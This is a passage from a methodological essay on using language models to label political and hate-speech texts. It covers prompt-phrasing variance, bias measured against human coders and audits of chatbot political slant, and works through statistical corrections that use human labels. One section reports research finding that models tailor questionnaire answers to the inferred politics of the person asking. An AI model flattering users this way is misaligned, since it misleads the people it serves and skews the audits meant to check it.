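| Gemma 3 12B | 52% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58% | 71% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 36% | 43% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 58% | 71% |
| Human labels | 50% | 50% |

A researcher using any of the four models would report more hate in the texts about Black people, although the human labels show no difference. Qwen 3 14B flagged too few texts overall and the other three flagged too many, so correcting the overall prevalence would not reveal the problem. Gemma 3 27B flagged about 63 per cent of the harmless texts about Black people, so heavy overflagging is not confined to 7-billion-parameter models.

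The models also differed in how well they ranked texts by hatefulness. Given one hateful and one harmless text chosen at random, the eight models on average gave the hateful text the higher probability of being hateful 69 per cent of the time for texts about LGBT+ people, 58 per cent for texts about Black people and 57 per cent for texts about women. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Some of the errors may come from the reference labels, because the researchers had to assign some texts aimed at several groups to just one.

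### Party names and other cues

The target group and the party name are cues that all phrasings share. Suppose a model uses five phrasings to score the hostility of the statement "Newcomers should wait five years for housing support," shown with the name of either a right-wing or a left-wing party.

| Party named | Phrasing 1 | Phrasing 2 | Phrasing 3 | Phrasing 4 | Phrasing 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
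| Right-wing | 66 | 61 | 70 | 63 | 65 | 65 |
| Left-wing | 51 | 47 | 56 | 48 | 48 | 50 |

The name changes the score by 14 to 17 points under every phrasing, and by 15 on average. A researcher who saw only the original statement would find five fairly similar scores and no sign of a problem. To detect the effect, the researcher has to remove or swap the name. Averaging over both names would cancel the effect for the same reason that reversing the order of the options does.

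Whether to remove names that reveal a party depends on the codebook. The party should not matter if the task is to judge the words alone, but a coder judging what the author meant may reasonably use it as context, and removing the name would discard evidence. Either way, the model and the coders should see the same information, because a difference between their labels is hard to interpret if only the model sees the names.

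*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology* examines a subtler cue, whether a news article is positive or negative about its topic. It compares ideology labels from expert annotators with those from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Without extra training, sentiment regularly had a larger effect on the models' labels than on the experts'. Training the models further on labelled examples often brought the effect closer to the human one. Llama also produced all the sentiment labels, so if it misread an article, the error could have affected both its sentiment and ideology labels and exaggerated the link between them.

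### Ideology scores and a propaganda audit

Messing's tests on political text used genuine paraphrases, written by Claude, unlike the four instructions in the abortion audit. In one test, model judges scored texts for ideology on a five-point scale or compared them in pairs. The general effect of phrasing was too small to distinguish from zero. Judges disagreed more about particular texts. Using one judge instead of three increased the variance of the average by 23 per cent for the five-point scale and 101 per cent for the paired comparisons.

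Averaging several phrasings was a weak substitute for using several judges. Messing simulated a developer who tries ten versions of a system and reports the best ideology score. Averaging eight phrasings with one judge reduced the developer's unfair gain by 12 per cent, while using three judges with one phrasing reduced it by 30 per cent.

In the propaganda audit, three models and nine human raters judged the same 50 answers about state institutions, with the models tested under five phrasings and three temperatures. Single combinations of model, phrasing and temperature matched the human majority on an average of 76.3 per cent of the answers, with a range from 66 to 84 per cent. Averaging over models and temperatures raised agreement to 80 per cent, outperforming 73 per cent of the single combinations. The gain is about two answers out of 50, and it is not evidence for averaging over phrasings,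 because the comparison did not average over them.

The 45 combinations tended to be less accurate on answers where they disagreed more, with a correlation of −0.68 between variance and accuracy. This is partly arithmetic, because with two possible labels, an answer that splits the combinations evenly must have an accuracy of 50 per cent, while one they all label the same way must have an accuracy of either 0 or 100 per cent. If the combinations had been right whenever they agreed, the correlation would have been close to −1. Low variance can also mean that the combinations agree on the wrong label, as happened with the stable but wrong PolitiFact ratings.

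### When people dispute the human labels

All these comparisons treat the human label as correct, and a critic could reply that the coders are the biased ones. High agreement among coders is not a sufficient answer. If r is the typical agreement between two raters, the reliability of an average of k raters is roughly

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For the nine raters in the propaganda audit, this gives 9 × 0.38/(1 + 8 × 0.38) = 0.85, the figure that Messing reports. But averaging would not have removed any slant the raters shared, and nine coders with the same politics could have reached equal or higher reliability. Hasanain, Moro and colleagues (2025) also found that agreement was not an adequate measure of correctness among annotators who looked for 22 persuasion techniques in memes under continuous expert supervision.

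Some conclusions hold even if the reference labels are wrong. Zephyr and Qwen labelled 27.7 and 44.5 per cent of the same tweets as opposing abortion, so at least one of them is far from the true figure. Definitions can also provide a test without human labels. Mamaev and colleagues used one definition of assassination that includes failed attempts and another that is identical except that the target must die. Any text that meets the stricter definition must also meet the broader one. Yet the models were inconsistent, excluding under the broader definition between 4.5 and 9.6 per cent of the texts they included under the stricter one.

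The coders labelled 189 of the 280 abortion tweets "against", and Qwen labelled 123 that way under the plain instruction. For Qwen's total to be right, the coders must have wrongly labelled at least 66 tweets "against", and for Zephyr's, at least 111. A researcher can test whether the coders made that many errors by having new coders with different views on abortion read the tweets on which the model and the original coders disagree, along with some on which they agree.

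When coders divide along political lines, keeping their labels separate is better than merging them into a majority label. Suppose two panels and two models label the same posts, with these invented results.

| | Left-wing posts labelled hostile | Right-wing posts labelled hostile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning coders | 15% | 30% | +15 |
| Right-leaning coders | 25% | 22% | −3 |
| First model | 18% | 27% | +9 |
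| Second model | 12% | 38% | +26 |

The difference in the first model's labels falls between those found by the two panels. The data show whose judgements the model resembles, but calling it biased would require deciding which panel is right. The difference in the second model's labels is larger than either panel's, so it is too large by both panels' standards.

Totals like these can hide errors that cancel, as Zephyr's did, so the researcher should also calculate, for each side, the share of hostile posts the model misses and the share of harmless posts it flags. The best place to start is with the posts on which both panels agree. If the model flags 5 per cent of the left-wing posts that both panels call harmless and 20 per cent of the right-wing ones, the coders' politics cannot easily explain the gap. These posts are likely to be easier to label than the rest, so their error rates may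 understate those for the whole collection. For the posts on which the panels disagree, the researcher can report error rates against each panel separately.

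## Political research in practice: conclusions, audits and corrections

Political researchers mostly use labels to test claims, such as that right-wing posts are more hostile than left-wing ones, and a small labelling error can change the result. Suppose 20 per cent of posts on each side are hostile and a model misses 10 per cent of those. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless posts from the left and 10 per cent from the right. Its labels are 94 per cent accurate for the left and 90 per cent for the right, but they put hostility at 22 per cent on the left and 26 per cent on the right. With 1,000 posts per side, this difference is statistically significant on a standard test, because a gap this large would arise by chance only about 4 per cent of the time if the sides were equal. With 10,000 posts per side, the false difference would look almost certain to be real.

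Errors that affect both sides equally make real differences look smaller. If a model misses a share m of hostile posts and flags a share a of harmless ones, the measured difference is the real one multiplied by 1 − m − a. With m = 0.3 and a = 0.1, a real gap of 6 percentage points is measured as 3.6, which a researcher may fail to detect.

### How often the conclusions are wrong

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often researchers reach wrong conclusions because of how they set up the model, by accident or on purpose, which is what the title refers to. They used 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including the economic ideology of British manifestos, stance in tweets, and hate speech. Eighteen models, all now old, labelled the texts at temperature zero under five to seven prompts per task. Only 36 per cent of the prompts were paraphrases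 that the researchers had generated, and some of the others added worked examples.

They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than another, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. They ran each test with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. The table shows how often the results differed.

| Labels from | False difference found | Real difference missed | Real difference reversed | Overall risk |
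|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random guessing | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns. It gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels, so the 31 per cent for the strongest models is not a simple share of the 2,361 hypotheses. The smallest model did barely better than random labels. Even when a model's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size was often wrong. GPT-4o's estimates were off by about 40 per cent on average, and only 2.7 per cent of them came within a tenth of the true size.

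Some of these errors are less serious because they occur when the human labels only just reach or miss statistical significance, where a few changed labels can change the conclusion without changing the evidence much. Error rates approached 70 per cent near that threshold but remained substantial far from it. The researchers also removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, so the remaining texts were probably easier to label than those in a typical political collection.

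Accurate labels could still lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels scored 93 per cent on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, yet led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Close agreement among the human annotators did not predict a lower risk of wrong conclusions.

#### Choosing a configuration to get a result

A researcher who tries many combinations of model and prompt can usually find one that gives the answer they want. At least one tested combination produced a false difference for 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses with no real difference. For the hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1 per cent of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3 per cent.

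These figures draw on all 18 models, which gives at least 90 combinations per hypothesis. Reversals were much rarer for any one combination, averaging 4 per cent with GPT-4o and 16 per cent with the smallest models. When Baumann and colleagues considered only the seven best models, at least one combination still produced a false difference for 69.7 per cent of hypotheses, and at least one hid a real difference for 68.1 per cent. Some combination almost always gave the correct conclusion too, so a reader who sees only one combination cannot tell whether its conclusion is correct.

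Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt choices account for less than 1 per cent of the explained variation in errors. Wording could still matter, because their analysis compared broad types of prompt, such as brief and detailed ones, and held accuracy constant. It explained only 15 per cent of the total variation. If different paraphrases distort different comparisons, the effect falls in the unexplained 85 per cent.

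### Averaging over texts

Models have done much better at placing politicians and parties on a scale. *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025) contrasts its own method with that of Le Mens and Gallego, who asked a model to place each tweet or sentence and then averaged the scores. Le Mens and Gallego placed US senators using 100 tweets each, British manifestos using their sentences, and European Parliament speeches in ten languages. The best models' scores correlated above 0.90 with benchmarks based on experts, crowd workers and senators' votes.

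This is averaging over texts, not over phrasings, and it cancels different errors.

| Error | 100 tweets, one phrasing | One tweet, five phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading of one tweet under every phrasing | shrinks | remains |
| Shift that one phrasing gives to every tweet | remains | shrinks |
| Misreading of one tweet under one phrasing | shrinks | shrinks |
| Shift in every tweet under every phrasing | remains | remains |

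If errors on individual tweets are independent and have a standard deviation of 15 points, the error in a senator's average over 100 tweets has a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. But if the prompt's wording adds 4 points to every score, the senator's average is still 4 points too high. A high correlation would not reveal this shift. Adding 4 points only to Republicans' scores would barely change the correlation either, but it would make the gap between the parties 4 points too wide.

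Benoit and colleagues scored 235 manifestos in 21 languages on six issues. Three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first wrote a 300- to 400-word English summary of what each manifesto said about an issue, then scored the summary on a seven-point scale. The average of the three models' scores correlated highly with country specialists' ratings. The researchers also scored 23 coalition agreements. Many theories predict that an agreement's position will fall within the range of the member parties' positions, and the models' scores fitted that prediction better than scores based on hand coding.

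The researchers tested nine wordings of each scoring prompt and concluded that small changes in wording were not critical. The version they chose tells the model that it is an expert with a doctorate and should think carefully. If the other versions varied the same instructions, the test is weak evidence about how rewording the issue scales themselves affects scores. The scoring prompts also included sample summaries with expert scores, which helps a model use the scale as the experts do.

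These successes are compatible with the failures that Baumann and colleagues found. Parties often differ by a large part of the scale, and averaging over many sentences removes most of the scattered error. A consistent error can much more easily create or hide a difference of a few percentage points between two groups of posts.

### What recent audits vary

#### Television news

Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) studied 408,464 episodes from six US stations in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*. GPT-4o scored segments from 10,000 episodes from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), and a smaller program trained on those scores labelled the rest. Four more models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout, then scored the same 10,000 episodes. Scores from all five models supported the main findings, including that Fox News was further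 from neutral than MSNBC.

All five models received the same prompts. The researchers randomized the order of options in the questions about topics and rhetorical strategies but did not vary the wording. The replication is therefore good evidence that the findings do not depend on one model's politics, but it does not test whether the shared prompt shifted the labels.

Such a shift would affect comparisons with the neutral score of 50 but not changes over time. From 2017 to 2020, Fox averaged 74.9 and MSNBC 34.3, which are 24.9 and 15.7 points from neutral. If another wording lowered every score by 5 points, the distances would be 19.9 and 20.7, so the two channels would be about equally far from neutral. MSNBC would still have moved 11.8 points to the left after the 2016 election, and Fox 6.3 to the right.

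Comparison with human coding limits how large the shift could be. Three research assistants scored 250 segments, and GPT-4o's scores explained 83 per cent of the variance in theirs. Unlike a correlation, this measure falls when all the scores are too high or too low, so a large shift relative to the coders is unlikely. The coders' scores could still be shifted in the same direction as the models'. The researchers also spread the 250 segments evenly across most of the scale, which makes agreement look better than it would in an ordinary sample, where most scores are near the middle.

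#### ChatGPT's election answers

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, reports an audit from the last days before the November midterms. It covered 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each question from the user's own account four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

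With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. An answer with memory and one without also differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The judges found a recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

Comparing a user's answers with memory on and off cancels any constant judge bias, such as rating every answer half a point too far towards the Republicans. Bias can remain if memory changes something that affects the judge's ratings, such as how much an answer emphasizes the user's concerns. Using judges from two companies helps only if their ratings are not affected in the same way.

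The project repeated its questions verbatim and reports no variation in the judges' instructions. Repeating the questions measures how much ChatGPT's answers vary when the wording stays the same, which is necessary for the comparison. It does not show whether users who worded the questions differently would get the same slant, or whether an effect of 0.1 points would remain under a different definition of "favours". The published results are preliminary.

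The mix of questions also matters, because an average over questions that researchers chose does not describe the answers people usually get. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01 per cent of US conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot.

#### Who the model thinks is asking

Some audits measure a chatbot's own slant by giving it political questionnaires. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that such tests also capture sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. It put 587 questions to six models with no introduction, with an introduction from "a progressive Democrat" and with one from "a conservative Republican". The questions and answer options stayed the same, so the test varied the context rather than the wording.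 Rewording the questions would not remove such sycophancy if every version gave the same impression of who was asking.

The same work classifies 36 of the 62 Political Compass statements as right-wing, 20 as left-wing and 6 as neither. A model that agreed with every statement would therefore endorse more right-wing statements than left-wing ones, however many paraphrases the auditor averaged.

#### The companies' own tests

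In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of even-handedness. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, it used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics, and models graded whether a chatbot helped both sides equally, acknowledged opposing views and avoided refusals. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) gives scores of 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for two Claude models, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced all of these models.

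The requests ranged from essays to humour, so the test covered many kinds of wording, but they were different tasks rather than paraphrases of one task. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a second round in which a different grader, GPT-5, graded 250 prompts to check the original grading. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, the model with the lowest score. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

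That disagreement is about what counts as even-handed, and a different instruction to the grader might have changed it. With 1,350 independent pairs, a score of 95 per cent would have a standard error of only 0.6 points, but that figure excludes uncertainty about the definition. The small gaps among the top four models are therefore much less certain than the sample size suggests.

OpenAI also tests its own models for political bias, and Axios reports that in October 2025 the company said GPT-5 showed less of it than any of its earlier models. Comparing models cancels errors that the grader makes equally on all of them, but not any bias toward the newer model's style. Axios's account of the announcement does not establish whether the result depends on how the grader's prompt was worded.

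### Correcting a biased estimate with human labels

Researchers can use a random sample of human labels to estimate a model's bias and subtract it, as well as to detect it. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, and prediction-powered inference, a closely related method, both work this way. The simplest version for estimating a prevalence has four steps.

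1. The model labels the whole collection. Suppose it labels 2,700 of 10,000 posts hostile, or 27 per cent.
2. The researcher draws 500 posts at random, and human coders label them without seeing the model's labels.
3. The researcher compares the two sets of labels on those 500 posts.
4. The researcher adds the average difference, human minus model, to the model's figure for the whole collection.

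Here are invented results for the 500 posts.

| | Human: hostile | Human: not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: hostile | 94 | 46 | 140 |
| Model: not hostile | 6 | 354 | 360 |
| Total | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The model labelled 28 per cent of the sample hostile and the coders 20 per cent, an average difference of −8 percentage points. The corrected prevalence is 27 − 8 = 19 per cent.

The uncertainty comes from estimating the difference on only 500 posts. Each post's difference is +1, −1 or 0, and the variance is

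52/500 − 0.08² = 0.0976.

The standard error is √(0.0976/500) = 0.014, so the 95 per cent interval is about 16.3 to 21.7 per cent. The human labels alone give an estimate of 20 per cent with a wider interval, 16.5 to 23.5. An ordinary interval around the uncorrected 27 per cent would be narrow, 26.1 to 27.9, and would exclude every value in the other two intervals.

#### When the correction helps

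The correction is more precise than human labels alone only if the differences between human and model labels vary less than the human labels do. Here the human labels have a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the differences have a variance of 0.0976, so the corrected estimate from 500 human labels is about as precise as one from 500 × 0.16/0.0976 = 820 human labels alone. With a poor model, the correction can reduce precision. At Mistral's error rates in the hate-speech audit, the differences would have a variance of 0.262, compared with 0.245 for the human labels, so a researcher would get a slightly more precise estimate by ignoring the model.

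A weight on the model's labels solves this problem. If w is the weight, the estimate is

human average in the sample + w × (model average in the collection − model average in the sample).

Setting w = 1 gives the correction above, and setting w = 0 uses only the human labels. The best weight in the example is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 19.3 per cent and narrows the interval to about 2.4 points either side. Confidence-driven inference, another method that Baumann and colleagues tested, learns such a weight and also sends the human coders more of the texts that the model is likely to mislabel.

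Sampling some texts more often than others is fine if the researcher knows the probabilities. Design-based supervised learning replaces each label with

model label + (human label − model label) / probability of selection

for texts that people coded, and keeps the model's label for the rest. In the example, every post had a 5 per cent chance of selection, so each of the 46 false alarms gets a value of 1 − 1/0.05 = −19. These values make no sense for individual posts, but they average to the correct 19 per cent, and the researcher can use them in a regression. The full method also uses the human-coded sample to improve the model's predictions. Neither version works with a sample that someone has picked by hand, because then the selection probabilities are unknown.

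#### Corrections in political research

Dutta and colleagues used this method to check which rhetorical strategies were associated with a conservative or liberal score. GPT-4o had assigned both the strategy labels and the scores, so its errors could have created a link between them. With the model's labels alone, reinforcing Republican viewpoints raised a segment's score by 17.1 points (standard error 0.16). After correction with the 250 human-coded segments, the effect was 21.4 points (standard error 2.8). Inflammatory language had a small but significant effect of +1.2 before the correction and an uncertain −3.5 after it. The main conclusion held, but the original standard errors were much too small.

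Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using human labels, none of which combined phrasings. When there was no real difference, uncorrected model labels produced a false one in 30 to 38 per cent of cases, even if some were replaced with human labels. Using 100 human labels and no model labels cut this to about 10 per cent. Confidence-driven inference, one of the corrections tested, reached the intended 5 per cent with as few as 100 human labels. However, the corrections missed real differences more often than the uncorrected mix of human and model labels, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, 1,000 human labels alone did best, with an overall risk of error of about 20 per cent.

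Researchers who report uncertainty accurately will miss more real differences. If a researcher splits the 500 human labels in the example evenly between left-wing and right-wing posts, and each side has the same variance as before, the difference between the two corrected rates has a margin of about 5.5 points. A real gap of 4 points would usually go undetected.

The correction also moves the estimate to the coders' standard, including any slant they share. Camuffo and colleagues advise against using language models at all for concepts whose validity is contested, where disagreement among experts is meaningful rather than just noise. If coders divide by party, a researcher can correct the estimate separately to the labels from each party's coders and report both results.

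### More phrasings or more human labels

Human labels cost far more than model calls, and trained coders cost more than crowd workers. Le Mens and Gallego paid $1.50 for GPT-4 to score 900 tweets and £1,626 for crowd workers to rate each tweet about 20 times, so one crowd rating cost roughly 70 times as much as one model score.

Suppose labeling all 10,000 posts with one more phrasing costs $10 and one human label costs 50 cents. The phrasings share a bias, and their prevalence estimates vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The researcher uses the mean share of "hostile" labels, not a majority vote. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for the same spending. The human-label errors are based on the variance of 0.0976 from the earlier example.

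| Extra spending | Extra phrasings: shared bias of 8 | Extra phrasings: shared bias of 1 | Human labels and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 3.2 | no correction |
| $20 | 8.2 (2 phrasings) | 2.0 (2 phrasings) | 4.9 (40 labels) |
| $50 | 8.1 (5 phrasings) | 1.6 (5 phrasings) | 3.1 (100 labels) |
| $250 | 8.0 (25 phrasings) | 1.2 (25 phrasings) | 1.4 (500 labels) |

Extra phrasings are the better use of the budget at every level shown if the shared bias is small, but they are nearly worthless if it is large. The researcher cannot tell which column applies without human labels, so must spend some of the budget on those first. With 100 labels, the researcher would detect a bias of 8 points about three times in four, but could not distinguish a bias of 1 point from none.

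Extra phrasings and human labels also work together. Camuffo and colleagues present repeated measurement as a way to reduce variance, and correction with validation data as a way to remove the remaining bias. If averaging five phrasings lowered the variance of the differences from 0.0976 to 0.08, 500 human labels would be as useful as 610 with a single phrasing. The four extra phrasings would cost $40, while 110 more labels would cost $55.

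### Fixing the prompts in advance

A researcher can still tilt the result by choosing among phrasings after seeing the conclusions each one leads to. Camuffo and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one is statistically significant. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models, prompts, settings, hypotheses and tests before the analysis and reporting the results for every registered configuration.

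For a prompt ensemble, the registration would include the exact phrasings, the rule for combining them and the treatment of unreadable answers. It should also describe how the researcher will draw the human sample. Researchers can still improve a prompt if they do so on separate texts before registering it. They also need to record the model's version. Benoit and colleagues repeated their analysis with three open-weight models and archived the files because, they note, companies change their closed models in ways outsiders cannot see.

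Suppose five registered phrasings give differences in hostility between right-wing and left-wing posts of 6, 5, 2, 4 and −1 percentage points. A researcher free to choose among them could report a difference of 6 points or no difference. The full report gives all five figures with their intervals, the average of 3.2 points and the corrected estimate. Because the five results come from the same posts and the same model, pooling them as independent studies would make the interval too narrow.

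Reporting the results for every phrasing guards against selective reporting better than against errors the phrasings share. Suppose each of five phrasings had a 26 per cent chance of showing a false difference. If their errors were independent, at least one would show it 78 per cent of the time, and all five only 0.1 per cent of the time. If they always made the same errors, all five would show it 26 per cent of the time. A reader who sees five significant results can therefore rule out that the researcher picked the one phrasing that worked, but needs the human labels to judge whether all five are wrong.
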